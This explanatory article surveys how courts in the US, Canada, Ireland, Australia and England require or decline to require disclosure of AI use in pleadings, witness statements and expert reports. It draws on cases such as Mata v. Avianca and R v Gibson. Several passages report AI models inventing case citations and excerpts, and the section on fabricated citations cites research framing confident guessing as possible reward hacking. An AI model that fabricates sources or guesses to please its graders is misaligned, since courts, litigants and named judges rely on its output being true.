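# Disclosing AI use in court documents, journal papers and regulatory filings

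## What counts as AI use in a document, and why readers ask about it

Disclosing AI use means telling a document's readers whether, and sometimes how, an AI system helped produce it. Since 2023, courts, scientific journals and regulators have begun to ask for such disclosure, each in its own form. They ask because they act on what they read. A judgment may depend on a brief, a publication on a manuscript, and a drug approval on a dossier. A consequential document is one that someone will use to make a decision with serious effects. A document's audience is the person or body that reads it to decide or rely on something.

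### Mata v. Avianca

The first rules on disclosing AI use followed an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the response. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the response.

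According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the plaintiff's response relied on decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. Castel couldn't find them either, and ordered LoDuca, the plaintiff's lawyer, to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, bore the names of three real judges and the docket number of an unrelated case. It began as a claim over a death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. LoDuca's colleague Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it, but testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

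On 22 June 2023, Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He faulted the lawyers for not checking the AI's output and for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court had questioned them, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He did not need a rule about AI to punish them, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes American lawyers answerable for the accuracy of what they file.

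A fabricated citation refers to a case, paper or source that does not exist. Language models produce them because they easily learn the regular form of a citation but may never have learned its arbitrary details, and they can fill in plausible ones instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors arise wherever a model cannot tell false statements from true ones, and persist because the tests developers use to grade models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) draws on their analysis to argue that more training data alone would not fix the problem, since the incentive to guess would remain. Walters and Wilder, whose figures appear in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of the academic citations it generated and GPT-4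 18%. Those models are now old, but the court cases have continued. By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database that Hicks (2026) cites in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

On 4 May 2023 Castel ordered one of Mata's lawyers to show why he should not be sanctioned, the law firm Hinshaw reported in *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). On 30 May Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on AI, which is a general instruction to everyone who files in a judge's cases. Three more federal judges had followed by 8 June, the day of the hearing in *Mata* and two weeks before the penalty. Given the timing, *Mata* probably prompted these orders. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Starr gave the more general reasons that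 generative AI makes things up and lacks the sense of duty that binds a lawyer.

### A scale of AI involvement

AI involvement is any use of an AI system in producing a document. The term is wide on purpose, and a rule that stopped there would catch nearly everyone. One of the four orders of 2023 did cover "AI" without qualification, and Ropes & Gray pointed out that it could sweep in search and document-review tools that lawyers had used for years. A rule therefore needs some way to distinguish more involvement from less. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in its commentary on English proposals, describes a range in litigation that runs from transcription and spell-checking, through research, summarising and rephrasing, to the generation of content. A fuller scale, for documents of any kind, has six steps:

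1. **Correction.** The system fixes spelling, grammar or format, or transcribes a recording.
2. **Editing.** It rewords, shortens or reorders text that a person has written.
3. **Research.** It finds sources, or summarises them for the author.
4. **Drafting.** It writes passages from a person's notes or instructions.
5. **Analysis.** It works out a result or an argument that the document then presents.
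6. **Production by an agent.** A system that carries out a long task in many steps, with no person directing each one, produces the whole document alone.

A document's place on this scale depends on the task, not the tool, since one chatbot can do all six. Most documents will sit on several steps. The scale also doesn't measure danger. Schwartz went wrong at the third step. Garfield Law, an English firm whose AI platform produces simple court documents, works much higher up, but its regulator requires it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for the work.

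### Administrative use and substantive content

A rule that exempts minor uses of AI has to define them. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published a definition that has since shaped the English debate. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report for consultation, classes as "administrative uses" AI that corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech, works as accessibility software or helps with formatting, provided it does not otherwise generate substantive content. Substantive content is the facts, evidence, analysis or argument in a document.

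What counts as AI use is clear at the extremes but hard to settle in between. The council's working group disagreed about legal-research software, whose results may end up in a written argument, and accepted that the distinctions vary with context.

For example, a lawyer drafting a witness statement might ask an AI tool to tidy the grammar, which is administrative, or to find a better way of putting what the witness said. Lawyers have long made such improvements by hand. But a witness's evidence is supposed to be in the witness's own words, and the council proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. The same rewording in a legal argument would have needed no declaration.

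*R v Gibson*, an English criminal appeal of September 2026 described in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), shows how far rewording can go. A police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that would put the offence in the higher harm category for sentencing. The result drew on what the victim had said, but the court thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had noticed this and relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually recounted, such as the attacker wearing a balaclava. The Court of Appeal held that the statement had not increased the sentence, and called the officer's conduct "deplorable". Checking those facts alone would not have revealed that an AI tool had changed the force of the evidence.

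A summary can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true. Avianca's motion in *Mata* depended on whether the claim had come too late, and in a dispute like that, leaving one date out of a chronology could change the outcome. The council suggested that using AI to summarise background facts or the procedural history might be unobjectionable, at least in witness statements not meant for trial.

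Translation is even harder to classify, because the system generates every word but, if it works well, adds no content of its own. The council did not classify it either way. It asked whether any further enquiry is needed once a human translator has certified the text as accurate. It also raised the possibility of allowing public machine translation, provided that the party names the tool and the other side can run the original through it.

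That last condition suggests that whether readers can still see the original is a better guide than the nature of the task. A translation comes with the foreign text, and a transcript comes with a recording if someone has kept one. The council worried that statements made with AI could mislead if there were no duty to keep notes or audio of the interview. Without the original, readers have to trust even a use that sounds clerical.

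The council's final report, in October 2026, defined AI use more by its effect on the document. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of AI use, not the tool, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). This approach avoids listing products that will soon be out of date. It also makes the witness's task harder, because "influenced" is broad and a witness may not know how much a suggested phrase shaped their own wording.

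### Five kinds of duty

Rules on AI use combine a small number of duties. The sample sentences below are illustrations and do not come from any rule.

| Duty | What the author must do | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of use | State that AI helped, sometimes with the tool, the passages and the manner | "I used ChatGPT to draft section 2 of this brief." |
| Declaration of non-use | State that AI did not produce or shape the substantive content | "No AI tool generated or influenced the substance of this statement." |
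| Verification certificate | Sign that a person has checked the citations or facts, whether or not the certificate mentions AI | "I have read every case in this brief, and each exists and supports the point I cite it for." |
| Explanation of method | Describe what the AI did, in enough detail for a reader to test the result | "The software sorted 4,000 inspection records by type of fault, and I re-sorted 200 of them by hand." |
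| Disclosure on request | Volunteer nothing, but be able to explain AI use if the audience asks | "Yes, I used AI to find these cases, and I then read each one in the law reports." |

Many rules require both disclosure of AI use and certification of accuracy. One federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, for example, requires a declaration naming the AI tool and the passages where it was used, and a certificate that every citation is accurate. Singapore's courts ask for nothing up front but may ask for a declaration later.

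A declaration of AI use alerts the reader but does not show whether the content is right. A verification certificate attests that the content is right without disclosing whether AI was used, and it is only as reliable as the checking behind it. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the response in *Mata* was true and correct, though he had read none of the authorities in it. On the evidence before Castel, he had not asked Schwartz how the research was done either. A declaration of use would at least have obliged him to ask, which may be its most useful effect.

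### Why readers ask

Readers most often ask about AI use so they can check accuracy. Castel wrote that fake opinions waste the opponent's money and the court's time, deprive the client of a chance to make real arguments, and harm the reputation of judges falsely named as their authors. A reader who knows that a model did the research knows where to look for errors. They need to check both that each source exists and that it supports the point. *Varghese* also cited genuine decisions that did not support its point, including one on punishing lawyers' misconduct under Rule 11, which it offered as authority on bankruptcy. The barristers Dolan and Hill think AI produces real but irrelevant citations more often than invented ones.

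Readers also ask about AI use to judge how much weight to give evidence. A first-hand account is persuasive partly because the words, gaps and emphasis are the witness's own. If an AI system supplied the emphasis, the account may still be true, but it is weaker evidence.

Readers also ask about AI use to find out who deserves credit for a document and whether a person has taken responsibility for its errors. Concern about responsibility does not always favour more disclosure. For legal arguments, for example, the Civil Justice Council thought it enough that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility, and it feared that naming the AI tool might seem to shift the blame onto the tool. As for credit, people who put their name on a document claim the thinking in it as their own, so readers who judge them by the work will want to know how much of that thinking was theirs.

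Finally, a reader may want to protect confidential material, which depends mostly on what the author typed or uploaded while preparing the document. One of the four judges of 2023, Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade, required filers to certify that their use of generative AI had not disclosed confidential or proprietary information to anyone unauthorised. The distinction between administrative use and substantive content does not help here. Transcription adds nothing of substance to a document, but a lawyer who sends the recording of a client interview to a public transcription service has still disclosed it to an outside party.

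## What to tell a court about AI in pleadings and legal argument

A pleading sets out what a party claims and the facts behind the claim. In a legal argument, the party tries to persuade the judge that the law supports that claim. Americans call this document a brief, Canadians a factum and English lawyers a skeleton argument. The person who signs either document speaks as an advocate, not a witness, which is why several courts ask for less disclosure of AI use in these documents than in evidence.

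An author first has to find the rule that applies, then classify the document, check every authority it cites, and finally declare, certify or stay silent. The checking is much the same everywhere, but courts disagree about the last step.

### Finding the rule

A rule on AI may be in the procedural code of a whole province, a notice that covers one court, or the standing order of one judge. Anyone drafting a court document has to look in all three places, and will often find nothing. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, searched for AI policies in July 2026 and found none at 167 of the 249 bodies. The other 82 had rules or guidance, most of which only warned people to be careful and verify their citations. Nineteen bodies required parties to disclose AI use, and six prohibited some uses.

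The count gives a small tribunal the same weight as a busy court, so it is a poor measure of how often a Canadian author has to disclose AI use. The Federal Court, which hears challenges to federal decisions and requires disclosure, may receive more than 33,000 new cases in 2026, according to *Alan Diner issues special order for immigration, citizenship matters* (So, 2026).

Legal research falls outside all six prohibitions. Four bodies ban some kinds of AI-made evidence, and two restrict what people may type into an AI tool. The Canadian International Trade Tribunal bars lawyers from entering other parties' confidential information, and a health tribunal in British Columbia bars everyone from entering any part of the record. An author can break input restrictions like these even if the final document contains no AI-written text.

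In US federal courts, the rule can vary by judge. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, issued a detailed order in May 2025 that applies only to cases assigned to him. It covers only generative AI, while Judge Michael Baylson's June 2023 order in the same district covered all AI. District judges often refer parts of a case to a magistrate judge, so one case can fall under two orders. It is safest to follow the more detailed order, since neither judge forbids a declaration that the other does not require.

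A rule for the whole court removes the problem. The Northern District of Texas, Judge Starr's court, had a court-wide rule by September 2024. Canada's Federal Court adopted a single national policy for a similar reason, because its judges see lawyers from provinces whose professional bodies give different advice. Justice Alan Diner, who then chaired the court's technology committee, explained this in a video that Schmitz (2024) described in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*.

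### Classifying the document

Most rules depend on what a document is for. The Civil Justice Council sorted English court documents into statements of case (the English term for pleadings), advocacy documents, witness statements and expert reports. The advocacy category includes skeleton arguments, chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries. Witness statements and expert reports require stricter declarations almost everywhere, so their authors need a different rule.

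Some documents both argue a case and state facts. A statement of case alleges facts, so it carries a statement of truth, which the client sometimes signs. A chronology contains only facts, yet the council treats it as advocacy. Classing a document as advocacy relaxes the duty to disclose AI use, but any dates in it must still be correct.

The duty to declare AI use is much wider in Canada's Federal Court than under the Texas rule, which applies to briefs. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) applies the Canadian duty to everything that a party prepares for litigation and submits, except records from the tribunal under challenge and expert reports, which fall under a separate code.

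### Checking every authority

Lawyers have a duty to check their citations whether or not they use AI. The leading English authority is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with fake citations in two cases. In one, a barrister bringing a claim against a London borough had cited judgments that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had used AI. Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that courts must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before" them. The court can enforce this with its existing powers, which range from public criticism and costs orders to striking out the case, referring the lawyer to a regulator, starting contempt proceedings and calling in the police.

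Ireland's High Court has given some of the most practical instructions on checking AI-assisted text, in Practice Direction HC142, which came into force on 1 September 2026. As McCann FitzGerald explains in *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), a person must control the verification, and running the text through the same or another generative tool does not count. The author must confirm that each case, statute or article exists and supports the point. Authors may read original sources inside an AI product, so a lawyer may read a judgment in an AI research tool but may not rely on the tool's answer about whether the judgment is real.

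Canada's Federal Court points authors to official court websites, established legal publishers and CanLII, a free public database of Canadian judgments. The country's Social Security Tribunal says that if a search of the legal databases does not turn up a case, the case may not exist.

Under HC142, an author who finds an error in a filed document must tell the court and the other parties without delay, explain it, supply clean and marked-up replacements, and normally pay the resulting costs. Someone who finds a problem in an opponent's document should raise it with the opponent first, and go to the court only if there is no adequate response. Macintosh Zheng found that almost no Canadian policy tells people what to do about their own mistakes. This gap matters because the lawyers in *Mata* made things worse by standing by their fake cases.

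National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) reported 138 decisions in which a Canadian court or tribunal flagged fictitious citations between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. The count rose from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026. By early July, Macintosh Zheng's total had reached 186.

None of these totals measures how risky an AI-assisted brief is. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of the 138 decisions, and some of the other fake cases may have had a different origin. Courtready, which Macintosh Zheng co-founded and which offers a citation-checking tool, acknowledges that its count misses decisions that CanLII did not publish or that its search terms did not catch. Judges are probably also looking harder for fake cases than they did in 2024. The researcher Damien Charlotin's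 worldwide count includes only decisions in which generative AI produced false material, and leaves out the larger number of filings that used AI without trouble.

Penalties for citing fake cases vary widely. In *Inconsistent consequences* (2026), Macintosh Zheng reviewed 177 Canadian decisions. One lawyer had to pay $17,550 personally, while another order was for $100. In 60 of the decisions, the adjudicator noticed the fake case and did nothing about it.

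### Declaring AI use up front

If a document contains AI-created content, the Federal Court's notice requires the party to say so in the first paragraph and, unless AI produced the whole document, to identify the paragraphs concerned. The court's sample declaration is one sentence, stating that AI was "used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". A declaration need not name the tool or explain how the author used it. The court also promises in the notice that a declaration will not, in itself, count against the party who makes it.

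The duty applies when AI's role resembles that of a co-author. An author who asks AI to criticise a draft, considers the suggestions and makes the changes by hand does not have to declare anything. The notice also exempts software that cannot generate new content, such as voice recognition.

Diner turned the idea of a co-author into a question that authors can put to themselves: is AI doing something that I would once have done, or given to a junior colleague? He worked through several cases:

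- An author who asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even after a person has confirmed that every case is real.
- Pasting AI text into a submission requires a declaration, and so does pasting in parts of an AI assessment of the other side's argument.
- Translation by AI requires one too, unless the author made the translation and used AI only for minor touch-ups.
- Checking grammar or spelling does not.

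The example of the leading cases goes further than the notice seems to. A lawyer who receives a list of cases, reads them and cites the useful ones is arguably considering a recommendation and acting on it by hand, which the notice exempts. Diner also exempted legal research software, though a research product with a built-in chatbot can answer the same question. It is better to declare AI use when it is unclear whether the notice requires it. The Federal Court's page on AI referred parties to Diner's video alongside the notice in September 2025, and Diner has since become chief justice.

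A lawyer who takes over a case may not know how the earlier documents were prepared. The court expects the lawyer to make best efforts to find out. If the lawyer still isn't sure but suspects that AI was used, Diner would like a declaration that says so.

The Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". A judge may then ask which parts were prepared with AI. The rule is broader than the Canadian one in one respect, because the words the Civil Justice Council quotes from it contain no co-author test. On a plain reading, it covers a lawyer who asked a chatbot to improve two sentences.

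Arteaga's order demands the most. It covers every complaint, answer, motion, brief or other paper, whether a lawyer or an unrepresented party files it. Anyone who has used generative AI must disclose that fact, identify precisely which portions contain generated content, name the tool and how they used it, and certify the accuracy of every citation to the law or the record. The certificate covers citations that the author found without AI as well. A statement that meets the order might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

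> I used ChatGPT to draft section II.B of this brief from my notes. No other section contains AI-generated content. I have checked every citation to the law and the record in this filing, and each is accurate.

Some Canadian tribunals ask for an intermediate level of disclosure. The Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board asks for a single sentence saying that the party used AI, while the Alberta Utilities Commission asks the party to identify the paragraphs where it used AI and explain how.

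### Certifying the checks instead

Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure instead require every factum to include a certificate that its authorities are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI to prepare it. Unlike a declaration of AI use, the certificate doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as AI, and it also covers fake cases that came from a careless colleague or an unreliable website.

The promise is also narrow. A case can be authentic but irrelevant to the argument, like some of those cited in *Varghese*. The Civil Justice Council reports that in New South Wales, Australia, authors who have used AI to prepare written submissions must verify in those submissions that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. Because this duty applies only to people who have used AI, the verification also discloses that use, which Ontario's certificate does not.

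Other bodies impose both duties. The Supreme Court of Yukon has required disclosure since June 2023 and added a certificate in 2026. The Ontario Land Tribunal requires a single declaration that AI was involved and that the filer has reviewed and verified every authority.

### Answering when the court asks

HC142 followed *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026), an Irish Court of Appeal judgment in a defamation case where the defendant had relied on AI-generated material that included non-existent authorities. The High Court adopted most of the judgment's guidelines but did not make disclosure compulsory in every case. The main reason came from Eileen Roberts, an Irish judge, who said that requiring disclosure "every single time" could create satellite litigation, meaning a side dispute over exactly what someone had done with AI (Law Society of Ireland, *Judiciary to issue detailed practice note on AI*).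 The Courts Service's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a companion direction for the Court of Appeal, in force from the same day as HC142.

An Irish author need not mention AI in pleadings and submissions unless the court directs them to. If it does, they must disclose whether they used generative tools and, if so, the nature and extent of the use. Under HC142, everyone should be able to answer. A lawyer who cannot remember which passages came from a chatbot six months earlier would struggle to do so, so the firm Holmes Law suggests keeping a record of AI use and of the checks that followed.

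Singapore's guide has applied in its Supreme Court, State Courts and Family Justice Courts since 1 October 2024, according to *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence*. A court there may ask a party who has used AI to declare that they followed the guide. The declaration covers only compliance, so a party could make it without describing what the AI did. Australia's Federal Court is closer to the Irish position. According to Policai's *Federal Court GPN AI practice note*, people must disclose how they used generative AI if the court requires it, which it may do in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. Those appearing before the court should also be able to explain their use.

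### No general duty

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended against a general declaration of AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents. Its final report made 15 recommendations, which Local Government Lawyer summarised in *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group also rejected any general requirement to name the tool. Parties should not need the court's permission to use AI, according to Carolino (2026) in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. The council wants a practice direction that restates lawyers' existing duties on accuracy and explains the sanctions for misuse. It also wants the legal regulators to consider joint guidance and ensure that training covers AI.

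These are recommendations, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules has not yet acted on them. For now, English judges work from guidance issued in October 2025, under which lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, though this depends on context. A judge may still ask a lawyer to confirm that they independently verified any research from a chatbot. An English advocate can face much the same question as an Irish one, but has no written duty to be ready for it.

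To see how the rules differ, suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point, reads each one in an official source, and writes the argument without AI. The lawyer would owe the following under the wording of each rule and under Diner's reading of the Canadian one.

| Court | What the lawyer files |
|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | A declaration in the first paragraph |
| Northern District of Texas | A disclosure on the first page |
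| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | A disclosure naming the tool and its use, plus a certificate for every citation |
| New South Wales | A verification of the citations in the submissions |
| Ontario | The certificate that every factum carries |
| Ireland | Nothing, but the lawyer must be able to explain |
| England and Wales | Nothing |

Arteaga's order fits this lawyer awkwardly. It requires the author to identify the portions that contain generated content, and here there are none.

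### Does notice help anyone check?

Diner's case for declarations rests on the adversarial system. A one-sentence declaration alerts judges, their clerks and above all opposing counsel to look more closely, and because it identifies the paragraphs concerned, they know where to look.

The value of notice depends on what the opponent would have done without it. Avianca's lawyers found the gaps in *Mata* without notice, and a competent opponent looks up the other side's cases in every brief. Notice helps more where the opponent is short of time, and the Federal Court's caseload suggests that many are. Its filings in 2026 may reach almost five times their pre-pandemic average, and the court said in December that its registry was struggling to process even routine notices on time.

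A more serious weakness is that people who read a notice and comply with it are likely to be the ones who also check their citations. If so, declarations will draw attention to the safer filings, while invented cases will appear in filings without one. Very few parties in the Federal Court have made a declaration, so an opponent can infer almost nothing from its absence.

The Civil Justice Council preferred to rely on the named lawyer, whom a regulator can discipline. It took this view of both statements of case and skeleton arguments, although only statements of case carry a statement of truth. Respondents to its consultation appear to have agreed. McCann FitzGerald cites a June 2026 update that reported a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough.

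Professional duties are not sufficient, since they applied to the lawyers in *Ayinde* and did not prevent the fictitious citations in that case, but this does not show that declarations would work better. Canada's count of fictitious citations rose while the Federal Court's notice was in force, but the count covers many bodies that have no disclosure rule, so the rise is not evidence against the notice.

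The council's more practical argument was that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal tools, and it may soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used it. The council also feared that declarations would prompt more questions for the court and add to delays. Any rule would first have to define which uses lawyers must declare, and the working group had already disagreed about legal research software.

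Diner's question avoids part of this difficulty, since the author can consider whose work the AI did without knowing how the software is built. But answering it means comparing the present with a time when the author did the work alone, which a lawyer who trained with AI research tools never had. The question will become harder to answer as those lawyers become the majority.

For filings that a lawyer signs, a certificate like Ontario's looks like better protection against invented cases than a declaration of AI use. It deals with the error itself, and it will not go out of date as the tools change. It would be stronger if, as in New South Wales, the signatory also had to certify that the cited cases are relevant. The case for a declaration is stronger where no lawyer signs.

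### People without lawyers

Professional duties do not bind people who represent themselves. The Civil Justice Council observed that judges can rely on a lawyer's duties but have no such assurance about an unrepresented party's legal submissions, and that even a scrupulous party may file something legally wrong. Unrepresented parties must not knowingly mislead the court, but they may do so unknowingly by citing an invented case.

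Courts have good reason not to discourage self-represented litigants from using AI. The English guidance for judges acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only legal help some litigants get. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian judges find these parties' filings have become cleaner, but also longer and more work to verify.

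The Federal Court of Canada applied its notice to everyone partly because it thought it unfair to place extra duties about AI on self-represented litigants alone while lawyers could point to their professional obligations. In Ireland, HC142 likewise holds people without lawyers to the same duties of accuracy and candour as represented parties. The Courts Service's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* explains the terms in plain language for them and for the lay helpers who may accompany them.

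The English council had no remit to propose rules for unrepresented litigants, but it said a declaration might at least alert the court to possible fictitious material, though people might ignore the requirement. Because so many respondents raised the subject, the council called for urgent work on guidance in its final report, according to Legal Futures. For now, English judges may ask unrepresented litigants whether they used a chatbot and what checks they made, and remind them that they are responsible for what they file.

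Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the council's working group, has suggested a different remedy. He told an audience that a strict limit on the pages in which litigants may outline their case would help judges cope with AI-drafted claims (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A limit would reduce how much judges have to read, but it would not help them identify which of the remaining cases were real.

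A person without legal training can check whether a case exists, given the name of a free database and instructions for searching it. Even trained lawyers make mistakes about whether a case supports an argument. Courts could therefore reasonably ask unrepresented litigants to certify that they have found each case and where they found it, and leave the rest to the judge. Macintosh Zheng adds that any policy should promise, as the Federal Court does, not to hold an honest declaration against the person who makes it, since some litigants will otherwise stay silent.

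## What to tell a court about AI in witness statements and expert reports

The Civil Justice Council would let English lawyers draft skeleton arguments with AI without disclosing it, but it wants declarations about AI use from witnesses and experts because courts decide the facts from their evidence. A judge who doubts a legal citation can look it up, but can't check a witness's memory that way.

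The contents of the declaration should depend on the type of witness. A witness of fact reports what they saw, heard or did, and has to declare that AI did not shape the statement. An expert gives an opinion based on specialist knowledge and may have a good reason to use AI in forming it, so they have to describe what the AI did in enough detail for the other side to test it.

### The witness's own words

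A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, but witnesses have never had to type it themselves. Dolan and Hill explain that police officers often take an account over the phone and read it back, and that lawyers may help with drafting or point out a relevant matter the witness has left out. The statement must still reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keep to the facts, and the witness must read it or hear it read before adopting it as true. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), a judge held that parts of a statement should be struck out because they argued the case.

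Trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes, follow a stricter practice direction called PD57AC. A lawyer may take the main responsibility for drafting, but the content must come from the notes or record of what the witness said, and the lawyer must sign a certificate.

Judges use a witness's wording to work out how sure the witness is. "I think" and "maybe" show the court where a memory is weak, and an AI asked to improve the prose is likely to remove them. The officer in *R v Gibson* went much further and asked Copilot for a statement that would make a judge weep. The sentencing judge noticed, but light edits to the wording are much harder to detect.

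### Declarations of non-use

New South Wales has a detailed rule, Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) applied the same text there from the same day, and the Local Court's *Practice Note* extended it to the Local Court from 12 January 2026.

Under SC Gen 23, nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference. Nor may they use it to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must contain a disclosure to that effect, which might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

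> Neither I nor anyone on my behalf used generative AI to produce, alter or rephrase the content of this affidavit or its exhibits.

The disclosure also covers exhibits that the witness prepares for the case, such as a summary table. A witness who attaches an old email does not have to say how its sender wrote it. In exceptional cases a court may permit AI for an exhibit, if the applicant identifies the program, its version, its privacy settings and the benefit of using it. The ban does not cover spell-checking, transcription, translation or work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting the statement.

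Ireland's HC142 takes the same approach to evidence and uses the same five verbs, so Irish witnesses cannot ask AI to rephrase their accounts either.

The Civil Justice Council's interim proposal used the same verbs, but it applied only to statements for trial and would have had the lawyer sign. The Council's October recommendation replaces the verbs with the "generated or influenced" test and has the witness of fact sign instead. Carolino notes that the declaration would not bar any particular tool. According to Legal Futures, a lawyer who prepares and signs a statement would not have to make a declaration unless giving evidence as a witness of fact.

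The drawback of changing the signatory is that the witness may have no idea what software the law firm ran on the draft. The lawyer knows that, but only the witness knows whether the words match the memory. A witness who has to sign will need to ask the firm, and a firm that wants the declaration to be true will need to keep track of the software it uses. In the Business and Property Courts, the lawyer's existing certificate could cover the firm's use of software.

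### One statement in four versions

Suppose a witness to a road accident dictates an account on a phone. Software transcribes it, and a language model then tidies the prose. The table shows four versions of one sentence and whether a declaration of non-use would still be true if the witness signed that version.

| Step | Text | New South Wales and Ireland | England (recommended) |
|---|---|---|---|
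| Transcription | "I think the van was, um, going pretty fast, maybe forty, and I never seen it stop at the lights." | True | True |
| Grammar | "I think the van was going pretty fast, maybe forty, and I never saw it stop at the lights." | True | True |
| Rewording | "I think the van was moving quite quickly, perhaps at forty, and I did not see it stop at the lights." | False | Arguable |
| Polishing | "The van was travelling at around 40 mph and failed to stop at the lights." | False | False |

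The first two versions are safe. SC Gen 23 exempts tools that only transcribe or correct grammar, and removing an "um" is hardly rephrasing in the Irish sense. The witness still has to read the transcript. If the software had dropped the word "never", it would have reversed the evidence. A test based on the result would catch that, even though transcription is normally an administrative use.

The third version keeps every fact and doubt but rephrases the witness's words, so the declaration is false in New South Wales and Ireland. In England, it depends on how a court reads the recommendation. The substantive content has not changed, which suggests the declaration is true, but the working group wanted the evidence "given in their own words", and these words are not the witness's. PD57AC may forbid the edit anyway. The Civil Justice Council thought that using AI to better express what a witness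 said would appear to go beyond what the practice direction permits.

The fourth version fails everywhere because it drops "I think", turns a guess at the speed into an estimate, and changes "I never saw it stop" to "failed to stop". A witness who looked away for a second could honestly say they never saw it stop, but not that it failed to stop.

Someone who asks a chatbot to "tidy this up" may get the fourth version instead of the second. The safest course is to use the software only for spelling and grammar and leave any other change to the witness.

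### What "influenced" might cover

English lawyers have objected that they cannot tell what the new word covers. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that it could cover even routine preparation and research. For example, a solicitor might use AI to pick 30 emails out of 10,000, then show them to the witness before the interview. If one of those emails reminds the witness of a meeting, AI has changed the statement without writing any of it.

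The word seems to address consultation respondents' fear that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. AI can also influence evidence through a witness's preparation, even if it drafts none of the statement. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reported that a trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. A rule that covered only who wrote the statement would not apply to a witness who had rehearsed from a chatbot's version of events.

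Both concerns are reasonable, but "influenced" is too broad for a declaration that lay people have to sign. It will make cautious witnesses worry about harmless uses, and careless witnesses will sign without thinking. New South Wales's exemption for preparatory work is clearer, but it probably exempts too much, since rehearsing from AI-generated notes could count as preparation. A better rule might distinguish AI that helps people find genuine documents from AI that gives the witness an account of the facts. The practice direction the council has asked for would be a natural place for this rule, since the council wants it to include guidance on preparing witness statements.

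There is also an argument against singling out AI. A solicitor can weaken or strengthen a statement without it, and judges complained about this long before 2023. Dolan and Hill attribute the wrong in *Gibson* to the officer's corruption of the evidence, which happened to involve AI. On this view the existing duties are enough, and a special declaration implies that a human ghostwriter would have been acceptable. It may also deter people who write badly or in a second language from using software that would help them.

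The argument for a declaration is that it warns witnesses who use a chatbot on their own, while they can still restore their original wording. A solicitor who rewrites a statement knows the rules and can lose the right to practise. A witness has neither that training nor that deterrent, and may not realise that improving the wording is a problem. Dolan and Hill themselves suggest adding a confirmation to the statement of truth, either that AI did not produce the statement or that the witness used it to assist. They note that the House of Lords recently introduced something similar for written evidence to its committees.

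### Why experts describe their use

An expert may need software to analyse a recording, search a very large set of data or run statistics, and SC Gen 23 lists all of these as possible uses of generative AI. Banning these uses would sometimes keep out the best evidence, so the Civil Justice Council accepted that expert evidence may properly include AI-generated material, provided that the expert identifies and explains it.

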